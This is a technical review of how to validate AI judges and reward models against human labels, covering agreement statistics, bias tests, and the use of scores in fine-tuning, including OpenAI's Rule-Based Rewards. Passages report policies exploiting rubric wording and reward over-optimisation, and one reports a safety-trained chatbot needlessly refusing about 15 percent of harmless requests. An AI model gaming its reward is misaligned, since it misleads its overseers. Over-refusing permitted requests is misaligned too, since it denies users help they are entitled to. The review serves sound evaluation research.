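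A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. It repeatedly draws a random set of responses and three human labels for each, replaces one label per response with the scorer's verdict, and calculates how much alpha changes. By default, the scorer may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha with the scorer included must stay above 0.56, with enough margin to rule out chance. In the example with three experts, the scorer that never flags anything would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.47 and fail. The test also works when different people label different responses, as is common with crowd workers.

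Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35 percent). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 47 percent. On one image dataset with known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test picks out accurate scorers, although it comes from a single task with clear answers. The allowance grows with human disagreement, so even random verdicts can pass when people hardly agree. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha among people is at least 0.2.

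### Judge's Verdict

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, ask whether a scorer's agreement with people looks like their agreement with each other. Three people compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1, and 54 language models did the same task. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models achieved it. Correlation alone can't detect a scorer that is consistently too harsh, so the researchers then calculated each model's kappa with each of the three people and took the average. They compared this with the kappas between the people:

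z = (model's average kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas.

Han and colleagues call a model "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. They found 23 human-like models and 4 super-consistent ones.

These categories are uncertain. Three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from just three kappas. The more those kappas differ, the wider the human-like range becomes, so uneven agreement between people makes it easier for a model to count as human-like. The baseline is also uncertain. Han and colleagues give the average kappa between people as 0.801, but a model with a kappa of 0.780 has a z of −0.04, which implies an average of about 0.78. They explain that the human average varies with the model in the group. If z were calculated from 0.801 with the same standard deviations, all four super-consistent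 models would count as human-like.

Even a reliable z above 1 would be hard to interpret. The model may make fewer careless mistakes than people do, or it may follow the majority and miss subtleties that a minority noticed. Han and colleagues say they can't tell from their benchmark which explanation is right.

A pass on the Alternative Annotator Test justifies using the scorer instead of another rater from the same pool, for the same kind of response and with the chosen allowance. A human-like result in *Judge's Verdict* supports only the narrower claim that the scorer's agreement with three particular people falls within their normal range. Neither method gives the scorer's sensitivity or specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that developers need both to correct a compliance rate. For the financial-advice rule, the confusion table should therefore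 come first, and a replacement test is a useful addition if developers plan to stop collecting human labels.

### How well current scorers agree with people

Medicine offers the largest collection of results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used language models as scorers and compared the results that some of them reported against human experts:

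| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

The rows come from different sets of studies, so the medians don't describe one typical scorer. Scorers generally did better on narrow tasks with explicit rubrics than on open-ended ones such as judging counselling responses. Reported agreement also depended heavily on the measure and the reference used. In one study, a raw agreement of 0.80 corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59. In another, a scorer agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 percent.

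An average can also hide a scorer's poor performance on one criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) collected 64 chatbot responses to messages written as if by people with psychosis. Two people answered seven yes/no questions about each response, such as whether it validated a delusion. Their kappa was 0.80 before they discussed and settled their disagreements. Kappa against the labels they agreed on was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

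Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across the criteria. Gemini matched the human labels perfectly on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, which is easy to see in the text. A majority vote of the three models reached only 0.34 on whether a response embellished a delusion. An overall kappa of 0.75 therefore gives little assurance that these scorers can find chatbots that feed delusions.

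Combining criteria can produce a high kappa even when the scorer cannot tell one response from another. Suppose 90 percent of responses break one rule and 10 percent break another, and a scorer always says "violation" for the first and "compliant" for the second. Its kappa is 0 on each rule, but across both rules it agrees with people 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, so its combined kappa is 0.8. Reese and colleagues were right to report each criterion separately, although with 64 responses per criterion the individual figures are rough. Their raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the labels may differ from a psychiatrist's.

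The best-known comparison with physicians comes from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which a model checks medical answers against criteria written by physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that the GPT-4.1 grader had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' labels, the same measure used in *JHealthBench-L*. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. The paper argues that the grader's score mainly reflects disagreement among physicians, which occurs in about 22.5 percent of cases and limits the score any grader could achieve.

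This makes it reasonable to treat the grader as roughly equal to another physician on average. Easy cases dominate that average, though, and the paper doesn't establish whether the grader performs well on disputed ones. The result also depends on which grader is used. *JHealthBench-L* tested other graders on a small part of the same physician-labelled data, where they scored 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other.

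Newer models can agree closely with people when the rubric is clear. In *SciIntBench* (2026), three people and two models judged how language models responded to requests involving research misconduct. GPT-5.5 matched the human majority on 90.8 percent of 997 responses, with a kappa of 0.857. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 91.5 percent, with a kappa of 0.868, but returned a usable verdict for only 973 of them. If the 24 missing verdicts count as errors, its agreement falls to about 89 percent, below that of GPT-5.5. Developers should therefore report how many responses the scorer failed to judge. Both models agreed with people least on responses to requests with a hidden purpose, where the people also agreed least with each other.

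Agreement also tends to be worse when responses are similar in quality. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 25 people for each response to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Reward models and prompted scorers matched human ratings less well on responses that were similar in overall quality but divided the raters. Some of this is unavoidable, because small errors can change the order of responses whose average ratings are nearly equal. But fine-tuning often requires choosing among similar responses from one policy, so a correlation measured on a mix of excellent and terrible responses will overstate how useful the scorer is for that purpose.

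### How many responses the test set needs

The precision of an estimate depends on the number of cases used to calculate it. The running example has 1,000 responses, but the scorer's sensitivity is calculated from only the 100 that are violations. The scorer caught 80 of them, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.87 by Wilson's method. The scorer might therefore miss as few as 13 percent of violations or as many as 29 percent. Specificity is calculated from the other 900 responses, and its interval is much narrower, from 0.93 to 0.96. For kappa, the interval is roughly 0.60 to 0.75.

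Developers can therefore choose the precision they want and calculate how many labeled violations it requires. If they expect a sensitivity of about 0.8, they need around 250 violations to estimate it within 5 percentage points, and about four times as many to halve that margin. If 1 percent of responses are violations, a random sample would need about 25,000 responses to contain 250 of them. Over-sampling suspicious responses and weighting the results requires labeling far fewer responses.

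Teams also need enough violations of each important kind. If the 100 violations include 20 in which the advice follows a disclaimer, and the scorer catches 16 of these, the interval for its catch rate on that group runs from 0.58 to 0.92. A team worried about disclaimers should collect more of these cases before drawing conclusions about them.

Smaller samples can be enough for other questions. Calderon and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 responses for their test, and Omar and colleagues found that about 100 is often enough for theirs, though yes/no labels need more. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 human labels per condition for analyses that combine human and model scores. But a random sample of 100 responses from the running example would contain only about ten violations. If the scorer caught eight of them, its sensitivity could be between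 0.49 and 0.94. A scorer can therefore pass a replacement test on a sample that is too small to estimate precisely how many violations it misses.

These intervals assume that the responses are independent, which is doubtful if a test set has 20 responses to each of 50 prompts. A scorer that misinterprets the car-loan question may score all 20 responses to it incorrectly. Developers can account for this by resampling whole prompts when they calculate the interval. *JHealthBench-L* similarly resamples its 77 medical cases instead of the 997 individual judgements.

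No formula corrects for a sample that leaves out the difficult responses. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) observes that researchers commonly validate scorers on whatever examples are convenient and seldom justify how many they use. It proposes planning the human and model ratings together and basing the sample size on how well the model's ratings predict the human ones. To estimate a compliance rate, developers should draw the test responses from the policy's actual output and decide how many to label before looking at the scorer's results.

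## Testing whether the scorer responds to the objective or to something correlated with it

Suppose that in the 1,000-response test set for the financial-advice rule, 80 of the 100 violations and 45 of the 900 compliant responses are longer than 150 words. A program that flags every response over 150 words would have the same sensitivity (0.80), specificity (0.95) and kappa (0.675) as the scorer in the running example, so these figures can't show whether the scorer detects advice or length. The difference matters when a policy gives short advice or long explanations.

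*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes judges that choose between two answers about an image and tend to prefer the more informative one. The more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32 percent of the original test pairs, and the judges were right more than 65 percent of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the pairs so that it was the wrong choice in half of them, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

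A simple first check is to run a crude model on the same test set. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) took seven public benchmarks for compliance with written rules and tested a model that only counts words and is not given the rule. Its AUC was about 0.90 or higher on four of them, so a good result on those four is weak evidence that a scorer applies the rule.

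### Pairs that differ only in compliance

The most direct test uses pairs of responses that are as alike as possible except that one breaks the rule. For the user with the car loan, one response might be "Repaying the loan would save 7 percent interest, while an index fund could earn more or less", and the other "You should repay the loan, which saves 7 percent interest, while an index fund could earn more or less." Someone who didn't write the pair should confirm both labels.

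Developers then count how often the compliant response gets the higher score, and how often the threshold falls between the two scores. The second count is stricter, because a scorer can score the compliant response higher and still pass both. A scorer fails this test if it often gives both responses the same verdict or scores the violating response higher.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a version of this test on HealthBench. For each of 493 conversations, one model wrote a response meant to satisfy a medical criterion and another wrote one meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, got both right in 37.7 percent of pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44.4 percent, and got both wrong in 17.8 percent. Tossing a coin for each response would get both right 25 percent of the time. The judge was small, so stronger scorers may do much better. Some of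 the machine-written pairs may also not have differed as intended, despite a manual check.

### Changing the length, format or tone

The complementary test changes a feature that shouldn't affect the score and leaves compliance unchanged. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) makes such edits by having a language model add a few explanatory phrases, insert a plausible citation or use more scholarly terms. For the financial-advice rule, developers could also make a response warmer or more confident. The scorer fails if its verdict changes or if its scores consistently move in one direction. The test set needs both violating and compliant responses, since extra length might make the scorer miss a violation without changing how it scores compliant responses.

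The kind of edit used in a test affects which biases it can detect. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), when two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate one in every pair. It also chose the answer with markdown formatting in every pair, but it penalised answers padded with obvious filler. A test that used only filler would have missed the model's preference for elaboration.

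*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests for length bias with both expanded and truncated answers. A judge that favors longer answers will choose an expanded answer over the original, and the original over a truncated one. A judge that responds to content should also choose the original over the truncated answer, but should not favor the expanded one. In the study's first formatting pairs, the formatted answer always came in the same position, so a preference for formatting could not be distinguished from a preference for that position. The study then added 50 pairs with the order reversed.

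### Changing the language

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested whether scorers treat the same content alike in 23 languages. Four prompted judges and four reward models scored professionally translated prompts and responses. The prompted judges' average scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a scale from 1 to 5, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of web pages was −0.81, so languages with less text online tended to get higher scores.

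The usual test for a reward model is whether it picks the better of two responses. This test doesn't detect a bias that raises both scores equally, because their order stays the same. One reward model correctly ordered 93 percent of English safety pairs and 87 percent of Ukrainian ones. But with the same score threshold for both languages, it accepted 23 percent of the English responses and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones.

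The prompted judges received instructions in the language they were judging, so the translated instructions may explain part of their shift. They can't explain the reward models' shift, because the reward models received no instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that scorers gave higher scores in languages where they were less certain, but uncertainty didn't account for the whole effect. Correcting each language's average shift reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61 percent on average. The correction requires identifying the language, which is unreliable when a text mixes several.

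### Separating compliance from quality

To test whether the scorer is responding to the rule or to general quality, developers should collect polished, well-reasoned responses that break the rule by telling the user to repay the loan, and clumsy or incomplete ones that follow it by making no recommendation. If the scorer passes the first group and flags the second, it is measuring general quality.

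Reward models are especially likely to respond to something correlated with the objective, because their training labels usually record which response people liked. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to random on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style. A prompted judge with a detailed rubric can have the same problem. *PReMISE* (2026) warns that a rubric can predict people's preferences on ordinary responses and still give high scores to bad responses that exploit its wording.

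### Unseen model families and the scorer's own family

To test whether a scorer works on unfamiliar writing, developers can leave one family of models out of its training data, as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-judge, and calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for that family's responses. A drop in sensitivity from 0.80 on familiar families to 0.55 on the new one, for example, would be a failure. The new family should also differ in style, since GPT-judge had more trouble with long answers than with unseen families.

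Sadhu and colleagues ran a similar test with sources of data instead of model families. They built a detector from a language model's internal activations and tested it on each of 11 sources after fitting it to the other ten. Its average AUC was 0.728 on sources it hadn't seen, compared with 0.849 when they fitted it to each source. Thresholds transferred much worse than rankings. When they kept a threshold from another domain, false-alarm rates were 77 to 94 percent.

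The scorer's own family needs a separate check. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families compare answers from all four, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers, only those of a relative. The table gives the share of comparisons each family won, counting ties as half:

| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
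|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Awuni and colleagues measure a judge's bias toward its own model family by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Simply comparing how often a judge chose its own family with how often it chose others makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. With the answers fixed, every family had an advantage of 3 to 8 points when the judge came from the same family, and adjusting for human preferences on a subset of the answers didn't reduce it. Text from a judge's own family was also easier for it to predict. Adjusting for this removed 61 percent of the measured effect, although this doesn't prove that familiarity causes it.

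Self-preference also affects yes/no verdicts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models as judges of whether responses met criteria that a program could check. It divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate for unrelated models, so 1 means no bias. On coding problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, but its few errors were concentrated in its own code. On instruction-following, only two judges had a clear bias. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself between four and five points more than a panel of judges did, after adjustment for its general leniency. This makes it more important to check GPT-5 Thinking's top result in OpenAI's Model Spec test, which it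 also graded.

Hiding the name of the model that wrote a response does little to reduce a scorer's preference for its own responses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8 percent of the bias. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Developers can check for the bias by using human labels to compare how often the scorer wrongly passes responses from its own family and from others, and by running a scorer from another family on the same responses.

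### Altering the rule

A prompted grader, or a shared scorer like Sparrow's, needs the rule's text as input, while a scorer trained only on the financial-advice rule doesn't. Developers can test whether a scorer applies the rule it is given by reversing the rule, so that the response must tell the user what to do with their money. If the scorer still flags "Pay off the loan today", which now complies, it isn't applying the new rule.

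Bagaria and colleagues reversed medical criteria while keeping the responses the same. The judge's verdict changed for only 16.8 percent of responses from one model and 32.2 percent of those from another. Some of the reversed criteria may not have been true opposites of the originals, since a response that never mentions aspirin can fail both "recommends aspirin" and "warns against aspirin".

Even when rules are reversed, a scorer could still learn the shortcut that strict-sounding rules usually go with violations. Sadhu and colleagues prevented this by pairing each of two rules with each of two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the label. For example, one rule could require a company to delete records within 90 days and the other to keep them for longer than that. A company that keeps records for 400 days breaks the first rule and follows the second, and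 a company that deletes them after 30 days does the opposite.

Guessing would get all four combinations in a set right 6.25 percent of the time. A prompted judge that had to answer immediately never got all four right in 200 sets. When it could reason step by step, the same judge got all four right in 74 percent of a sample of 40 sets. The sample was small, but the result shows that the task is solvable and that a fast scorer may just be recognising scenarios that sound like violations.

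Some changes to the rule, such as moving an exception within its clause, should not affect the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) accepts a rewording as equivalent only if three annotators agree that it preserves six properties, including the rule's scope, exceptions and default verdict. In *LPG* (2026), shuffling a list of rules changed many verdicts, while removing the rule that a response had broken often left the verdict unchanged.

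### Comparing the scorer's reasons with people's

For this test, raters mark the sentence that breaks the rule and the clause of the rule it breaks, and the scorer does the same. Developers then compare the marks on responses that both labeled as violations. If the raters marked "most people pay it off before they invest" and the scorer marked the mention of a 7 percent loan, their agreement on the verdict may be a coincidence.

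*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' and clinicians' reasons for calling medical answers incomplete. In 8,725 cases where a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same main omission only 24.6 percent of the time and entirely different omissions 30.2 percent of the time. GPT-5 Mini matched the omissions, which adds some uncertainty to these figures. The judges were also barely better than chance at finding incomplete answers, and an answer can leave out many things. A better scorer with a narrower rule should therefore match people's reasons more often.

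Even when a scorer gives matching reasons, it may not have used them to reach its score. Sadhu and colleagues tested a guard model, a classifier that screens text for violations, which correctly cited the position of the relevant clause 91 to 95 percent of the time. When they replaced that clause with one that permitted the behaviour, the verdict changed in only 7.1 percent of cases. Developers can run a similar check by removing the sentence that people marked as advice and seeing whether the scorer then passes the response. This check also works for scorers that give no reasons.

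### A worked example

Suppose the financial-advice scorer orders 184 of 200 compliance pairs correctly (92 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 87 to 95 percent), but changes its verdict on 30 of 200 pairs that differ only in length (15 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 11 to 21 percent). The first result is far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the scorer responds to advice or something very close to it. The second shows that its verdict also depends on which version of a response it receives.

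The next step is to check the direction of those 30 changes. If the longer version passes in about half of them, the scorer is probably unstable near the threshold. For a prompted scorer, developers should rescore some unedited responses to see how many verdicts change anyway. Suppose instead that the longer version passes in 26 of the 30. A split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests if length had no consistent effect. If 22 of those 26 are violations, and the length pairs include 100 violations in total, then making a violation longer changes its verdict from fail to pass 22 percent of the time.

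Developers could still use this scorer to measure a single policy whose responses are about as long as those in the human-labelled test set. They shouldn't use it to compare a brief policy with a wordy one, and they shouldn't train on its scores yet, since training can amplify the bias.

To repair a trained scorer, developers can add pairs of short and long responses with the same label to its training data, and collect enough short violations and long compliant responses that length no longer predicts the label. For a prompted scorer, they can add examples of long violations to the prompt and compare versions on the tuning set. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a way to make a reward model less sensitive to length without retraining it. Developers should also check the labels of the 16 compliance pairs that the scorer got wrong, then look for a common cause, such as a disclaimer.

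A repair can worsen a scorer's bias on other data. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction raised the correlation between one reward model's scores and response length from 0.369 to 0.441 on an unfamiliar benchmark. After a repair, developers therefore need to repeat both tests with new pairs and recalculate sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled responses.

### Inferring what training rewarded

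Another approach starts with a policy that has already been trained and works backwards. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use copies of the policy saved at successive points in training. Their method, Obj-Disco, looks for a few objectives in plain language whose weighted scores approximate the reward:

reward ≈ w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

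where s₁ is how well a response meets the first objective and w₁ is that objective's weight.

A language model compares responses to the same prompts from different points in training and generates objectives that could explain how the responses changed. Model judges score the responses on each objective, and the method picks the one that most reduces the error in the predicted reward. It keeps that objective only if several judges can apply its description consistently and its average score follows a smooth trend during training. The next round focuses on prompts where the predicted reward is still inaccurate.

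To validate the method, Chen and colleagues trained new policies on the inferred objectives and scored them with the original reward. The new policies consistently earned more than 90 percent of the reward earned by policies trained on the original. This held both for a reward the researchers had built from three known objectives and for public reward models. The result is good evidence that the inferred objectives can substitute for the original reward, but not that they are the same as the objectives behind it, because training on a close correlate could earn a similar reward. The percentage also includes any reward the policy would have earned before training.

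Support from human studies was more modest. Participants picked the right objective from four options 39.9 percent of the time after seeing examples the method had chosen, compared with 25.5 percent after seeing random examples. In another study, participants chose which of four models behaved most like the original trained policy. They picked the one trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6 percent of the time and the best alternative 27.1 percent of the time.

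In 20 of 34 trials with a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, Obj-Disco found an undesirable objective, such as being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. Asking a model to list objectives from a single random sample never found one. In 15 trials, a list of 15 objectives written in advance also found one, which isn't a statistically clear difference from Obj-Disco's 20.

Obj-Disco missed the problem in the other 14 trials. It is also expensive, needs saved copies of the policy, and relies on model judges that may share the scorer's biases. Because it can only be used after some training, a developer could do a short trial run and apply the method to that before starting the main run. If "opens with a disclaimer" had a large weight for the financial-advice scorer, the developer would have reason to make pairs of responses that differ only in the disclaimer.

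### Shortcuts that nobody thought of

Developers can test only for shortcuts they have thought of. A scorer that passes tests on length, tone and language may still react to something else, such as the number of percentages in a response.

Testing a scorer with compliance pairs doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut. If two responses differ only in compliance, a scorer that relies entirely on some other feature can't tell them apart, whatever that feature is. The test is weaker for a scorer that uses both the objective and a shortcut. The scorer in the worked example ordered 92 percent of compliance pairs correctly and still had a serious length bias.

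Automated searches can find some of the remaining shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched human preference data without a list of suspected biases and found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals helped predict which response was preferred. A scorer could learn these shortcuts from the data, but the search doesn't show whether a particular scorer uses them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposed explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs, tested the explanations by editing the responses, and identified six likely biases. Training on examples that targeted such biases improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks.

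These searches have mostly found biases that researchers already knew about. This shows that the searches can work, but gives little indication of how many unfamiliar biases they miss. Developers therefore also need people to read a random sample of new responses that the scorer passed, including some with very high scores, and turn any unexpected mistake into a new set of pairs.

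## Using the scores in fine-tuning

Developers can use a scorer's output to train a policy to imitate its own high-scoring responses, to train it to prefer the higher-scoring response in a pair, or as a reward in reinforcement learning. These methods use different information in the scores, so a scorer that works well with one may work badly with another.

### Imitating high-scoring responses

In the simplest method, filtering, the policy writes several responses to each prompt and the scorer rates them. Developers then use the best response to each prompt, or every response above a threshold, for supervised fine-tuning. If the policy writes eight answers to the car-loan question and the best one has a compliance score of 0.96, the developers train on that answer as if a person had written it.

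Filtering works only if the policy sometimes gets the answer right. If all eight answers tell the user to repay the loan, the best of them is still a violation. A threshold would reject all eight, but the policy would then learn nothing from that prompt.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used filtering to adjust particular behaviours. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, and picked the response to each prompt with the highest weighted sum of scores on 89 of them. They then changed individual weights, kept the prompts and candidate responses the same, and fine-tuned three open models on the responses that now scored highest. A higher weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful.

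In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report on training coding models, Alibaba's Qwen team describes having a model write four versions of each web page. A judge tried them out in a browser and picked the best. Fine-tuning on the chosen pages raised the model's score on a human-graded benchmark from 78 to 84.

### Training on better and worse pairs

Filtering discards low-scoring responses, although the policy could learn from them what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both high- and low-scoring responses. The scorer rates two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the higher-rated one more probable relative to the other.

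Let a be the natural logarithm of the factor by which the better response's probability has changed since training began, and b the same for the worse response. The loss is

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−β(a − b)))].

This is the Bradley–Terry loss used to train reward models, except that the policy's changes in probability replace the scores. At the start, a and b are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one, a − b is 1.39. The loss then falls to 0.22 if β is 1, but only to 0.63 if β is 0.1, so with the smaller β the policy has to move much further from its starting point to get the same reduction.

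The pairs can come from a stored collection or from the policy as it trains. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) took them from a policy as it trained. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. A judge compared the two stories in both orders, and the researchers dropped any pair for which the two verdicts cancelled out.

DPO ignores the size of the difference between scores. A pair with compliance scores of 0.96 and 0.94 counts as much as one with 0.96 and 0.03, though the ranking within the first pair may be due to chance. When the scores measure compliance with a rule, it makes sense to use only pairs where one response scores clearly above the threshold and the other clearly below it.

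### Using the score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, developers usually train the policy to maximise

expected score − β × KL divergence from the starting model.

The expected score is the average score of the policy's responses to the training prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The coefficient β sets how much the expected score must rise to offset an increase in the KL divergence.

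Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a neutral explanation that scores 0.95 and a recommendation that scores 0.05, and the starting model gives each half the time. Its expected score is 0.50. A policy that gives the explanation 90 percent of the time has an expected score of 0.86 and a KL divergence of

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

With β at 0.1, the change raises the objective from 0.50 to 0.82. With β at 1, it lowers the objective to 0.49, so it isn't worth making. The best policy at that setting would give the explanation only about 71 percent of the time.

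The penalty limits over-optimisation by keeping the policy close to the kind of response on which developers tested the scorer. But it also limits improvements. DPO's loss comes from the same objective, in which β sets the strength of the penalty. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β in their story experiments. They measured quality with Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses in pairwise comparisons, and used a larger model to judge the comparisons. The policy's rating never rose above about 378 with β at 0.1, but it reached 1,122 with β at 0.002, the lowest value they tried.

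Many of the studies in this section use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As in J1's training, it compares each score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The difference, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores, is the response's advantage. Training reinforces responses with positive advantages and discourages those with negative ones. For four answers to the car-loan question, the mean is 0.61 and the standard deviation 0.37:

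| Response | Compliance score | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains both options without recommending either | 0.95 | +0.34 | +0.93 |
| Refers the user to an adviser | 0.90 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| "Most people pay it off before they invest" | 0.55 | −0.06 | −0.16 |
| "Pay off the loan today" | 0.03 | −0.58 | −1.57 |

If all four responses score 0.95, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from their scores. The same happens if all four score 0.03, even though the policy then has much more room to improve.

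Near-ties cause a different problem. If the scores are 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96, the standard deviation is only 0.007 and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Dividing by the standard deviation gives these trivial differences about as much influence as the difference between an explanation and a violation, and it trains the policy on noise if the differences are just noise in the scorer.

### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

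OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), was an early system that trained a policy directly on a prompted model's yes/no judgements. The researchers wanted a chatbot that refused harmful requests politely and answered harmless ones. Human rankings had proved unreliable for teaching this. In one experiment, when ranking responses to messages about self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries. Changing the guidelines on refusals could also mean collecting new labels.

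The researchers broke the desired behaviour down into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticises the user". They then used rules to rank responses by which propositions were true. For a request the chatbot should refuse, a response with a brief apology and a plain refusal ranked highest, a judgmental refusal ranked lower, and a response with the disallowed content ranked lowest. For a harmless request, refusals ranked low.

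The grader was a language model with a separate prompt for each proposition, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" in the reward. To tune these prompts, they labelled 518 responses themselves: 268 for requests the chatbot should answer, 132 for requests it should firmly refuse, and 118 for messages about self-harm that called for a gentler refusal. They tried graders of four sizes, the largest comparable to GPT-4. From smallest to largest, average accuracy on the propositions was 43.8, 68.1, 74.8 and 93.6 percent. The researchers had tuned the prompts on these same labels, so accuracy on new responses was probably somewhat lower.

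The reward was a weighted sum of the grader's probabilities, added to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

Each φ is a number from the grader, such as the probability that the response is judgmental, and each w is its weight. Some of the numbers, such as the probability that a response was ideal, combined several propositions. There were 18 to 23 numbers, depending on the kind of request.

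To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the chatbot should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the disallowed content. The rules gave the correct order, and the researchers chose weights that minimised the hinge loss for each pair:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response).

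The loss is 0 only when the better response scores at least 1 higher than the other. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a disallowed answer and 1.0 to a good refusal. Without the rules, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 2. If the weighted sums add −1.0 to the disallowed answer and +1.5 to the refusal, the totals are 1.0 and 2.5. The refusal now ranks first, and the loss is 0 because 1 + 1.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 is negative. With so few weights, fitting them took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

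The researchers then trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning on the total reward. They compared it with two others, one trained only for helpfulness and one whose reward model had also learned from human safety rankings. Members of the team who knew the policy well judged the responses without seeing which model wrote them. They labeled 283 of the requests as harmless and 70 as calling for a refusal.

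| Training | Free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the two percentages the way it usually combines precision and sensitivity. The model trained on human safety data was the safest of the three, but it scored lower than the one with Rule-Based Rewards because it refused about 15 percent of harmless requests, compared with 3 percent. F1 gives harmful answers and needless refusals equal weight, so a developer who considers harmful answers much worse could reasonably prefer the model trained on human data.

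The lead of 1.3 points over the helpfulness-only model is too small to be conclusive. A separate test on 790 unsafe prompts from real users gives clearer evidence that the rules made the chatbot safer. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that played no part in the training, rated as safe 85.7 percent of responses from the helpfulness-only model, 95.2 percent from the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards and 98.8 percent from the model trained with human safety data.

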